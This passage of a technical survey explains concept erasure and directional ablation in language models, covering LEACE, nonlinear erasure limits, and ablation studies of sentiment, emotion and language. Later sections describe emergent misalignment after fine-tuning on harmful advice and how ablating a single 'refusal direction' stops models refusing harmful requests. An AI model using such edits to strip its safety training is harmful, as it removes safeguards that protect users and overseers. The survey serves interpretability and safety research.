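The first step subtracts the mean and whitens the data, so that every direction has variance 1 and different coordinates are uncorrelated. The second step uses $P$ to pick out the part of the whitened state that correlates with the class labels. The third step uses $W^{+}$ to convert this part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from $h$.

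Whitening makes it easy to see why the edit is the smallest possible. Every original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened components, some correlated with the labels and some not. Guardedness requires dropping the correlated components. Since the components are uncorrelated with one another, adjusting the remaining weights cannot make up for any of the loss, so the smallest edit leaves them unchanged.

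With two classes, the whitened states correlate with the labels along a single direction, $W\Delta\mu$. The projection onto it is

$$P = \frac{W\Delta\mu\,(W\Delta\mu)^{\top}}{\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}.$$

Substituting this into the formula, with $W^{+}W = I$ and $WW = \Sigma^{-1}$, gives

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

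The vector $w$ is Fisher's discriminant. Using the pooled covariance instead of the within-class covariance changes only the length of $w$, which cancels in the fraction. LEACE therefore uses the position along the discriminant to determine how much to subtract along the mean difference.

The two-coordinate example used earlier to compare the discriminant with the mean difference shows the benefit. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, and the mean difference is $(2, 0)$. We also assume that the classes are equally large and the data are centred, so $\mu = 0$. The discriminant is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. For $h = (3, 1)$ the fraction is $(3 - 0.8)/2 = 1.1$, so LEACE subtracts $1.1 \times (2, 0) = (2.2, 0)$ and leaves $(0.8, 1)$. Orthogonal projection removes the first coordinate entirely and leaves $(0, 1)$. LEACE keeps 0.8 because the second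 coordinate predicts that value for the first. The second coordinate has the same average in both sentiment classes, so the part of the first coordinate that it predicts does too.

If each text's correct label is known, an even smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues show that subtracting the difference between the text's class mean and the overall mean is enough. The table compares the edits in this example.

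| Edit | $(3, 1)$ becomes | Mean squared change | Distance left between class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the discriminant | $(1.66, 2.07)$ | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Ablate the mean difference | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 0 |
| LEACE | $(0.8, 1)$ | 1.36 | 0 |
| Subtract the class mean, if the text is favourable | $(2, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |

Ablating the discriminant changes the hidden states least but leaves the class means well apart. When the discriminant and the mean difference point the same way, LEACE is the same as directional ablation with a reset to the average.

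LEACE can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In early experiments, applying it repeatedly made hidden states grow without limit at some layers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. The blend still makes the class means equal.

### Erasing gender and parts of speech

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They erased gender from its final hidden states for short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, although LEACE had removed only one of the 768 dimensions. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

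The classifier also became fairer, as the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained it on the edited hidden states, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew again to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the average hidden states of women and men are equal across all biographies, but not within each profession.

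The next experiment erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for the 18 categories. The older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category. With LEACE, the damage to BERT's predictions was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, while with the older method it was greatest at layer 6. Probes, by contrast, predicted parts of speech most accurately at earlier layers.

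Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer to erase a property from the whole model. An edit at the first layer changes the hidden states at the second, so edits fitted separately on the unedited model may no longer make the class means equal when applied together. Concept scrubbing therefore fits LEACE at the first layer, edits the hidden states, runs them through that layer, and repeats these steps on the output at each later layer.

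They removed part-of-speech information from the inputs to every layer of seven models. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions. They also tested spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that extends ablation of the mean difference to many classes. SAL does not reset the removed component to its average. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the error of a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

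| Model | Untouched | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

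Random removal did almost no harm, so the models evidently depend on linearly readable information about parts of speech. SAL also removes that information but did much more damage than LEACE in every model. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

However, after LEACE removed grammatical information from four Pythia models, three of them predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. Small edits at each layer can add up to a large one, and almost every prediction depends on grammar. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower properties.

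### What nonlinear readers can still recover

Two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. If every favourable review has the value 0 along some direction, and unfavourable ones have −1 or 1 equally often, a linear probe learns nothing from this value, but squaring it separates the classes perfectly.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to close this gap for gender in word embeddings. A kernel method applies a linear classifier to a transformed version of the data, which might include squares and products of the coordinates. They removed gender in the transformed space and trained a network to convert the result back into ordinary word vectors. This worked fairly well against a classifier using the same kernel with the same settings, whose average accuracy fell from over 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel.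 But a small neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy after erasure with any of the seven kernels. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, even a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%.

Yet linear erasure did as well as erasure with nonlinear kernels on a standard test of whether male and female names lie closer to scientific or artistic terms. The association fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel. Linear erasure may therefore be enough to weaken stereotyped associations, even though it is far from enough to hide gender.

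A stricter approach is to match the classes' whole distributions as well as their means. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) searched for an orthogonal projection that makes the two distributions similar. Applying LEACE first made the search more effective. On a similar set of biographies encoded with BERT, a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% it could reach by guessing. However, the projection kept only 150 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

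Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a property without destroying other information. In the worst case, the hidden states could contain the property in encrypted form. It would then be computationally infeasible to find the property and, they argue, to remove it without damaging other information.

### The limits of perfect erasure

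Any method must lose some information, and Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) calculated how much in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. Let $A$ be the property, $X$ the original hidden state and $Z$ the edited one. The mutual information $I(Z; A)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $A$. Erasure is perfect when $I(Z; A) = 0$, so no reader of any kind can use $Z$ to predict $A$ better than by guessing.

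The edited state can then retain at most

$$I(Z; X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

bits about the original, where $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the hidden state that remains once the property is known. The proof is short. Since $Z$ is computed from $X$ alone, $I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X \mid A)$. The first term is zero, and the second cannot exceed $H(X \mid A)$. If the edited state retains more than this limit, it leaks at least one bit about the property for every extra bit.

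For example, suppose there are four equally likely hidden states, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for favourable reviews and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for unfavourable ones. Identifying the state takes 2 bits, one of which is the sentiment. An edit that sends $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one point and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another hides sentiment completely and keeps the other bit, which is the most information any such edit can keep.

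This works because the states of the two classes have matching probabilities. If the unfavourable states had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the favourable ones stayed at 0.5 each, perfect erasure would still be possible, but the edit would have to send some states to a randomly chosen point and would lose more information. In experiments with artificial data, LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the property, while two earlier nonlinear methods hid the property but compressed the data into a small region. The edits that Chowdhury and colleagues derived reached the limit when the class probabilities matched.

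Their derivation assumes a finite set of possible hidden states, each belonging to only one class, which the eraser can therefore determine with certainty. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the idea to continuous hidden states but still needs a nearly perfect predictor of the property. When the predictor misclassifies a text, the method treats the text as a member of the other class and moves its hidden state in roughly the wrong direction.

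Saillenfest also notes that infinitely many edits reach the limit. Some would scramble the reviews within each class, which would preserve every bit of information but make the result useless to the later layers. MUtE narrows the choice by assuming that changing the property mostly shifts a hidden state along the mean difference. It then maps a text's hidden state and its shifted counterpart to the same point. On the BERT biographies, MUtE reduced nonlinear gender probes to chance accuracy. Professions could still be predicted with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% before erasure and 51–55% after the two older nonlinear methods.

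### Erasure with an autoencoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) addresses the same limit by training a network. An encoder turns the hidden state $X$ into an erased version $Z$, and a decoder learns to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ and the property's label $C$. Because the decoder receives the label separately, $Z$ does not need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between $Z$ and $C$.

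If reconstruction is perfect and $Z$ is independent of the property $C$, then $Z$ retains exactly $H(X \mid C)$ bits, the most that perfect erasure allows. Training may not find this ideal solution. The proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of $C$, which may well be false for reviews. For instance, if horror films get worse reviews than documentaries, then genre is evidence of sentiment, and no edit can keep all of the genre while hiding all of the sentiment. In simulations, small violations of this assumption caused only small losses.

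The main competing method was Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), which also targets nonlinear dependence. Simai and colleagues compared the two methods on the biographies at settings where gender could still be predicted with about the same accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained with and without profession labels. The autoencoder was trained without those labels.

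| Source of hidden states | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder kept more useful information in all four cases, but it did not completely hide gender, especially in LLaMA. The experiments used stored hidden states, which suits a company that wants to share them without revealing a property. A running model cannot use $Z$ directly, because its later layers take ordinary hidden states as input.

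Simai and colleagues edited a running model by decoding $Z$ once with the label "toxic" and once with "non-toxic", then adding the difference to the original hidden state. This lowered the average toxicity score of text generated by Qwen2.5-7B from 0.163 to 0.074. However, this method is steering, and the erasure guarantee does not apply to it. In the ideal case, a toxic hidden state and its harmless counterpart have the same $Z$ and receive the same shift, so the gap between them remains, just as it does after subtracting a fixed multiple of a direction.

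## Does removing one direction remove the property?

Ablating a single direction usually weakens a property considerably without eliminating it. Any edit to the hidden states might disturb a model's output, so researchers need a control, most often the ablation of a random direction. They also need a model that shows the property before the edit.

### Sentiment in film reviews

Tigges and colleagues ran their ablation experiment on Pythia-2.8b, using one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which human readers had labeled by sentiment. They added "Review Sentiment:" after each review and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they ablated the DAS direction, which they had trained to change the model's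 predictions, at every token and every layer.

Accuracy fell by 38 points to 62%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. The average gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong word shrank by 71%. Ablating random directions in the same way changed both measures by less than 1%.

Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. When the researchers instead replaced the entire hidden state at each comma with the average comma state, which erases everything that distinguishes one comma from another, accuracy fell by 19 points. Almost everything that the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along the one direction. This is strong evidence for a single direction, but only at one kind of token.

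A second experiment with the same model measured how much sentiment information the punctuation carries. In each short story, one character loves parties, another hates them, and the model predicts how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers replaced the information passed from the story to later tokens with information from a version with the opposite preferences. Replacing it at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, at the commas alone by 37%, and at both by 75%. In a variant with full stops, the punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text followed each preference. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them with no extra text, and 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens. In long texts, an edit at the emotional words alone could therefore miss even more of the sentiment than it does in a one-sentence review.

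### Emotion directions and the size of the edit

A random direction is a weak control if ablating it changes the hidden states much less than ablating the concept direction does. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/2,048 of a hidden state's squared length. A concept direction may account for many times more, so removing it could do more damage simply because the edit is larger.

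Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this. They estimated directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, in two Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each emotion's direction points to it from the average of the other seven, so the eight directions add up to zero and span only seven dimensions. They removed this seven-dimensional space at one middle layer while the models judged whether tweets and film reviews were positive or negative.

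Removing the emotion space lowered accuracy on tweets by more than nine points from about 87% in both models, while removing a random seven-dimensional space lowered it by less than one point. But the emotion space contained 4.7% of the hidden states' squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger one, compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for the random spaces. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each text so that it changed the hidden states only as much as the random removal did. Judging by the average sizes, this meant removing roughly 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The table shows accuracy losses in percentage points.

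| Model | Texts | Loss from full removal | Extra loss over random removal of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Tweets | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | Tweets | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Film reviews | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | Film reviews | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The extra losses on tweets remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but those on film reviews did not. A second procedure confirmed the tweet result only for the smaller model. Much of the original nine-point difference therefore came from the size of the edit. However, the matched test shows only whether a model is more sensitive to emotion directions than to others for the same amount of change, while full removal shows how much it loses when the whole component is removed.

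It is also unclear whether the lost information concerns emotion. For the tweets, the emotion space contained 57–59% of the squared length of an ordinary sentiment direction, and this overlap could account for part of the effect. Khan and colleagues also tested a version of the space after removing the main pattern of variation in neutral text from it. For the larger model on film reviews, the loss caused by full removal then fell from 4.2 points to 0.3, so most of that loss may have come from general features of text.

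Full removal reduced these models' above-chance accuracy on tweets by about a quarter. On film reviews from the same collection that Tigges and colleagues used, the reductions were 4% and 10%, far less than the 76% in Pythia. The two studies used different models and different interventions. Khan and colleagues edited one layer, so later layers could restore the sentiment, and they took their directions from emotion labels. Tigges and colleagues edited every layer along a direction they had trained to control the answer.

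### Asking a question instead of answering

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) ablated a direction for a whole way of responding. Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts that requested text with a mildly inappropriate tone or emphasis, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend.

On half of the set, Jalal-Kamali computed the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at the last token before the reply, and ablated this direction at all 80 layers on the other half. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. A panel of six language models judged the replies and found the following numbers of clarifying questions.

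| | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction ablated | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

In the first half, 14 prompts stopped producing a question and 2 started to. In the second half, 18 stopped and none started. Ablating the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies but had almost no effect on whether they contained a question. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, although they came from different prompts. An estimator that corrected for scatter separated the prompts about equally well, but its two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, so the plain mean difference was more stable with so few examples.

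The random direction had the same length as the fitted one, but ablating it may not have removed as much of the hidden state, a problem that Khan and colleagues corrected for. It is also unclear what the fitted direction represents. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had never produced these replies, predicted them with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 87% for the large model's own hidden states. Some of the prompts are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model may represent that. The ablation may therefore have weakened the large model's representation of ambiguous requests as well as its tendency to ask about them.

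### Translation and language identity

Ablating language-related directions tests whether a model has one component for all languages or a separate one for each. The answer for the task of translating differs from the answer for the identity of a language.

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) studied translation in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. A function vector represents a task. To obtain one, they showed a model lists of English words with their translations, found the parts of its attention layers that contributed most to correct answers, and added up the average outputs of those parts. They computed separate vectors for translation into French, German and Spanish. They tested each vector on 120 English words by measuring how the correct translation in each of ten target languages ranked among all possible next tokens.

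Adding any of the three vectors improved the correct word's rank in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and the improvement was largest in languages where the word had started far down the list. Ablating a vector worsened the rank, again including in languages not used to compute it. Depending on the model, six to eight of the ten most important attention components for each language pair were the same for every pair. These models therefore seem to have a largely shared component for translating.

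To check that the ablation had not damaged the models, Laiyk and colleagues ran eleven standard benchmarks. Most scores changed by at most two points, and the largest change was one model's drop from 73% to 70% on yes-or-no questions. However, the translation measure counts a word's fall from 5,000th to 10,000th place as a large loss, even though the model would not have produced the word in either case.

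Language identity behaves differently. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for it among the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the entries that were active on every one of 100 sentences in a language, then discarded those also active on strings of random tokens, because such entries respond to things like punctuation. This usually left fewer than five entries per language.

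Ablating the two strongest entries for a language made the model clearly worse at predicting text in that language but hardly changed its predictions in other languages. The effect was generally larger in later layers. But ablating the entries for English did almost nothing at most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of English may be entangled with its general concepts and spread over many entries. Removing a few directions may therefore be enough to remove Portuguese or German from a model, but no comparably small set has been found for English in the same model.

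### Why the "pain axis" result shows little

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (*The Pain Axis*, 2026) studied 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, negative emotion and other related states. Adding this direction to the hidden states during neutral prompts made all 25 models write about worthlessness, failure and hurt. The authors leave open whether any model experiences anything.

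The researchers tested several ways of removing the pain direction on 100 conversations in which a user insults, dismisses or manipulates the model. As controls, they also removed a fear direction, a negative-emotion direction and a random direction. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies stayed essentially the same. The exception was the smallest chat model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which treated the hostility as a joke in 26 of 100 replies after the removal of two versions of the pain direction, and in none after any of the control removals.

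Tagliabue and colleagues regard the null result as weak evidence. Before the ablation, most of the models had responded to hostility by agreeing with the user or stating that an AI has no feelings, so there was no distress for the ablation to reduce. Unlike steering, which tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the direction, so the behaviour has to be present beforehand. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment it was, since the model asked questions in 42% of cases and the rate had plenty of room to fall. Some of Tagliabue and colleagues' ablations were also incomplete. For instance, removing a different direction at each layer reduced the component they measured by only about 40%, so they put more trust in the methods that brought it to zero or close to it.

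In their steering experiments, they gave a 32-billion-parameter model five choices between a harmful option and one that did nothing. The model chose the harmful option in 44% of cases with the pain direction added, compared with a median of 22% for 100 random directions. But 22 of those random directions had at least as large an effect as the pain direction, which an experiment with a single random control could easily have missed.

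### Why removal is often partial

The simplest reason for partial removal is that the estimated direction is slightly wrong. Suppose the property shifts hidden states along a true direction $d$, and the researcher ablates an estimate whose cosine similarity with $d$ is $c$. The fraction of the shift that remains along $d$ is

$$1 - c^2.$$

If the removed direction has a cosine of 0.9 with $d$, 19% of the shift along $d$ remains. The edited shift also has a part at right angles to $d$, and its total length is 44% of the original, so a probe in a new direction could detect it. A cosine of 0.9 is realistic. Jalal-Kamali's two directions have a cosine of 0.82 with each other, so if their errors were independent, each had a cosine of about 0.9 with the direction they both approximate.

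The property may also occupy more than one direction. Tigges and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with the film-review template. When they swapped only the sentiment component at the adjective and the verb between favourable and unfavourable reviews, 58% of the model's predictions reversed. When they swapped all the information that the relevant attention components used at those words, 97% reversed. They suspect that sentiment could split into more specific properties, and that their direction may be only the largest component shared by several sentiment tasks.

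Even when an ablation covers every layer, later layers can compensate by using other directions that carry the property. Tigges and colleagues say this self-repair may be why their direction did not account for all of the model's performance.

### Removal during and after fine-tuning

The timing of a removal can matter as much as the choice of direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared removals during and after fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

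Nadaf studied a Qwen2.5 chat model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the differences between the hidden states reflect how the speaker was described. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects and define a small "persona subspace".

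After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, as judged by a language model. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

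Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned worked much less well. It eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while the random control had practically no effect. The model seems to need the subspace to acquire the behaviour but can then express much of it without the subspace, although Nadaf notes that the later intervention may simply have been weaker.

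Edits to the weights were even less effective. Preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights along the subspace left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Nadaf also tried to clear the subspace from a model's weights after training. A new estimate of the persona subspace from the edited model lay about 97% inside the cleared subspace, and adding it restored the misalignment at the same strength as before. This edit targeted directions in the weights that barely overlapped with the ones fine-tuning had used, so a better-targeted edit might succeed.

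The fall to 0.0% may have happened because the removal prevented the model from learning to play any bad character. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, which makes it hard to tell whether this explanation is right. The random subspace matched the persona subspace in number of dimensions but not in how much of the hidden state it contained, the same mismatch as in Jalal-Kamali's control. All the measurements come from one model.

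Removal and subtraction can also have opposite effects during training. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), cited by Nadaf, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised its misalignment rate from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for the constant push in one direction.

### One refusal direction or many?

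The most studied behaviour in this debate is refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline certain requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

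The finding shows that removing one direction can suppress a behaviour, but the behaviour may still depend on several directions. Suppose a model refuses only when one component detects a harmful request and another turns that detection into a refusal. Removing either component would prevent the refusal, so a researcher could find two quite different directions that each suppress refusal when ablated. If either component could trigger a refusal by itself, removing one would have little effect. A successful ablation therefore shows that the model has no complete backup for what the researcher removed, but not how many components the behaviour depends on.

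In later work, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) identified several independent refusal directions, as well as cones of up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all directions formed by adding a few basic directions with non-negative weights, and any direction inside it can control refusal. There is evidence for both chains and backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) cites work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that separates detecting harm from refusing, and work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones.

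Joad and colleagues compared refusals made for different reasons. A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, is incomplete, exceeds the model's abilities or treats the model as a person. They estimated a direction for each of 11 such categories in three chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the model for which they report the geometry, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

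Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Adding a direction more strongly made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

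Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Removing the safety direction greatly reduced safety-related refusals, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests in the other categories. Joad and colleagues also tested each direction on a common set of harmful requests that the unmodified models had refused. Most of the single-category directions stopped only a minority of these refusals, while a single direction estimated from all the categories together stopped 70–87%. The safety direction stopped only 2–14%, which is hard to reconcile with its large effect on safety-related refusals in the first test. The strength of each direction is therefore uncertain, but the combined direction had the advantage in all three models.

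A shared component would explain how the directions can differ so much and still have similar effects when added. Sentiment provides a simple illustration. Suppose tone has its own direction in each of 11 kinds of review, and each direction is an equal mixture of a shared part $s$ and a part $e_i$ that belongs only to that kind:

$$d_i = \frac{s + e_i}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where all the parts have length one and are at right angles to one another. Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the range for refusal. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, so adding any one of them also adds a good deal of $s$.

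Ablating one of them, however, leaves half of any shift along $s$, by the formula $1 - c^2$. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels their individual parts and gives a direction whose cosine with $s$ is 0.96. Ablating this average leaves only 8% of the shift but barely affects the individual parts, so a model could still represent much of what is specific to each kind of review.

Joad and colleagues' analysis of refusal with sparse autoencoders supports this picture. They found a small core of dictionary entries that were active across the categories, and many others that were specific to one or a few. The specific entries matched particular reasons and styles, such as legal disclaimers.

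### One direction for all languages?

Whether one refusal direction works for every language is less settled. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reported that a direction estimated in English also suppressed refusals almost completely in other languages. As the title indicates, the claim is limited to languages in which the models had already learned to refuse. When a model refuses only weakly before the edit, an ablation experiment can measure little change, as with the pain axis.

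Results for other properties do not settle whether a refusal direction works across languages. The translation vectors worked across languages, while the entries for language identity each affected only one. Refusal could use a shared direction, like translation, but the model might recognize harmful requests less reliably in languages it knows poorly. The direction could then have a smaller effect in those languages.

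### What each view explains

A single direction can largely control these behaviours, but it is a poor description of how models represent them. In many chat models, one direction is enough to change most refusals of harmful requests, and the sentiment and clarifying-question experiments show similarly large effects. A single refusal component would not explain why the directions for different categories lie so far apart, why the wording of refusals depends on which direction is used, or why other kinds of refusal remain after the safety direction is removed.

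The multi-direction view accounts for these findings, but directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are not independent mechanisms, and much of their effect may come from the part they share. The number of directions also depends on how finely researchers divide the property. Eleven categories of refusal yield eleven directions, and a finer division would yield more, so the count is weak evidence of how many separate components a model uses.

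The variety of texts used to estimate a direction matters most when removing a property. A direction estimated only from film reviews may remove the tone of film reviews but leave much of the tone of restaurant reviews or political speeches. A direction estimated from many kinds of text should capture more of what their tones share, but removing what is specific to one kind would require further directions.

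## How can a direction be carried from one model to another?

Estimating a good direction takes labelled texts and a lot of testing, and researchers usually repeat the work for every model. They can avoid some of it with a transfer map, a function that turns one model's hidden states into approximations of another's. They fit the map on unlabelled text and then use it to convert the direction. How they convert it depends on whether they will use it to steer, probe or ablate.

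### Why a vector cannot be copied

A hidden state has 2,304 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter version, so a vector from one cannot be used directly in the other.

The same coordinate can mean different things in two models, even if they are the same size. Suppose someone swapped the first two coordinates of every hidden state in a model and adjusted all the weights to match. The model would write exactly the same text, but a sentiment direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$ would become $(0.8, 0.6)$. There is likewise no reason to expect the coordinates of separately trained models to match.

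In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) work out which changes to a model's coordinates its later layers can undo. If each layer read the hidden state directly, later layers could undo any invertible linear change. But the layers of most language models first rescale the hidden state to a standard length. After that, they can undo a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale, but not the stretching of a single axis. The angles between a model's directions are therefore a real property of the model, even though its axes are arbitrary.

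### Fitting the map

Call the model that has the direction A and the model that needs it B. The usual transfer map is affine,

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b,$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' hidden states for the same text. To fit it, researchers run both models on many texts and record pairs of hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut in half, and kept the hidden state at the last token. This choice also gets around a difficulty with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Two models may split "unwatchable" differently, so their tokens do not line up, but at the last token both have read the whole text. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired models that share a tokenizer, so they could use every ordinary token in 180,000 excerpts from web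 pages.

The researcher must also decide which layers to pair. Most studies match relative depth. For example, Sadeghi and Becker paired layer 14 of 32 in Llama with layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger model whose hidden states correlated best with that layer's. For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, this was layer 10 of GPT-2 medium.

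Pairing each layer of B with a single layer of A may be too simple. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network that predicts each layer of B from a weighted mixture of all the layers of A. Across 42 pairs of models, the weights mostly matched layers by depth, but each layer of B drew on a band of neighbouring layers in A. Restricting the mixture to a single layer made the predictions worse on every retrieval measure. Between models of similar size, one retrieval score was 0.83 for the learned mixture and 0.73 for pairing by relative depth, though the gains on other measures were smaller. The mixture changes with the prompt and is followed by a nonlinear step, so there is no single matrix to multiply a direction by. Sudakov and colleagues instead keep the probe or steering vector in its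 original model and convert the other model's hidden states to work with it.

With the pairs in hand, ridge regression finds the $M$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum \|h_B - M h_A - b\|^2 + \beta \|M\|^2,$$

where $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. A map from the smaller Gemma 2 model to the larger one has more than eight million entries, enough to fit accidents of the sample. The penalty $\beta$ discourages large entries, and researchers choose its strength by testing the map on texts left out of the fit.

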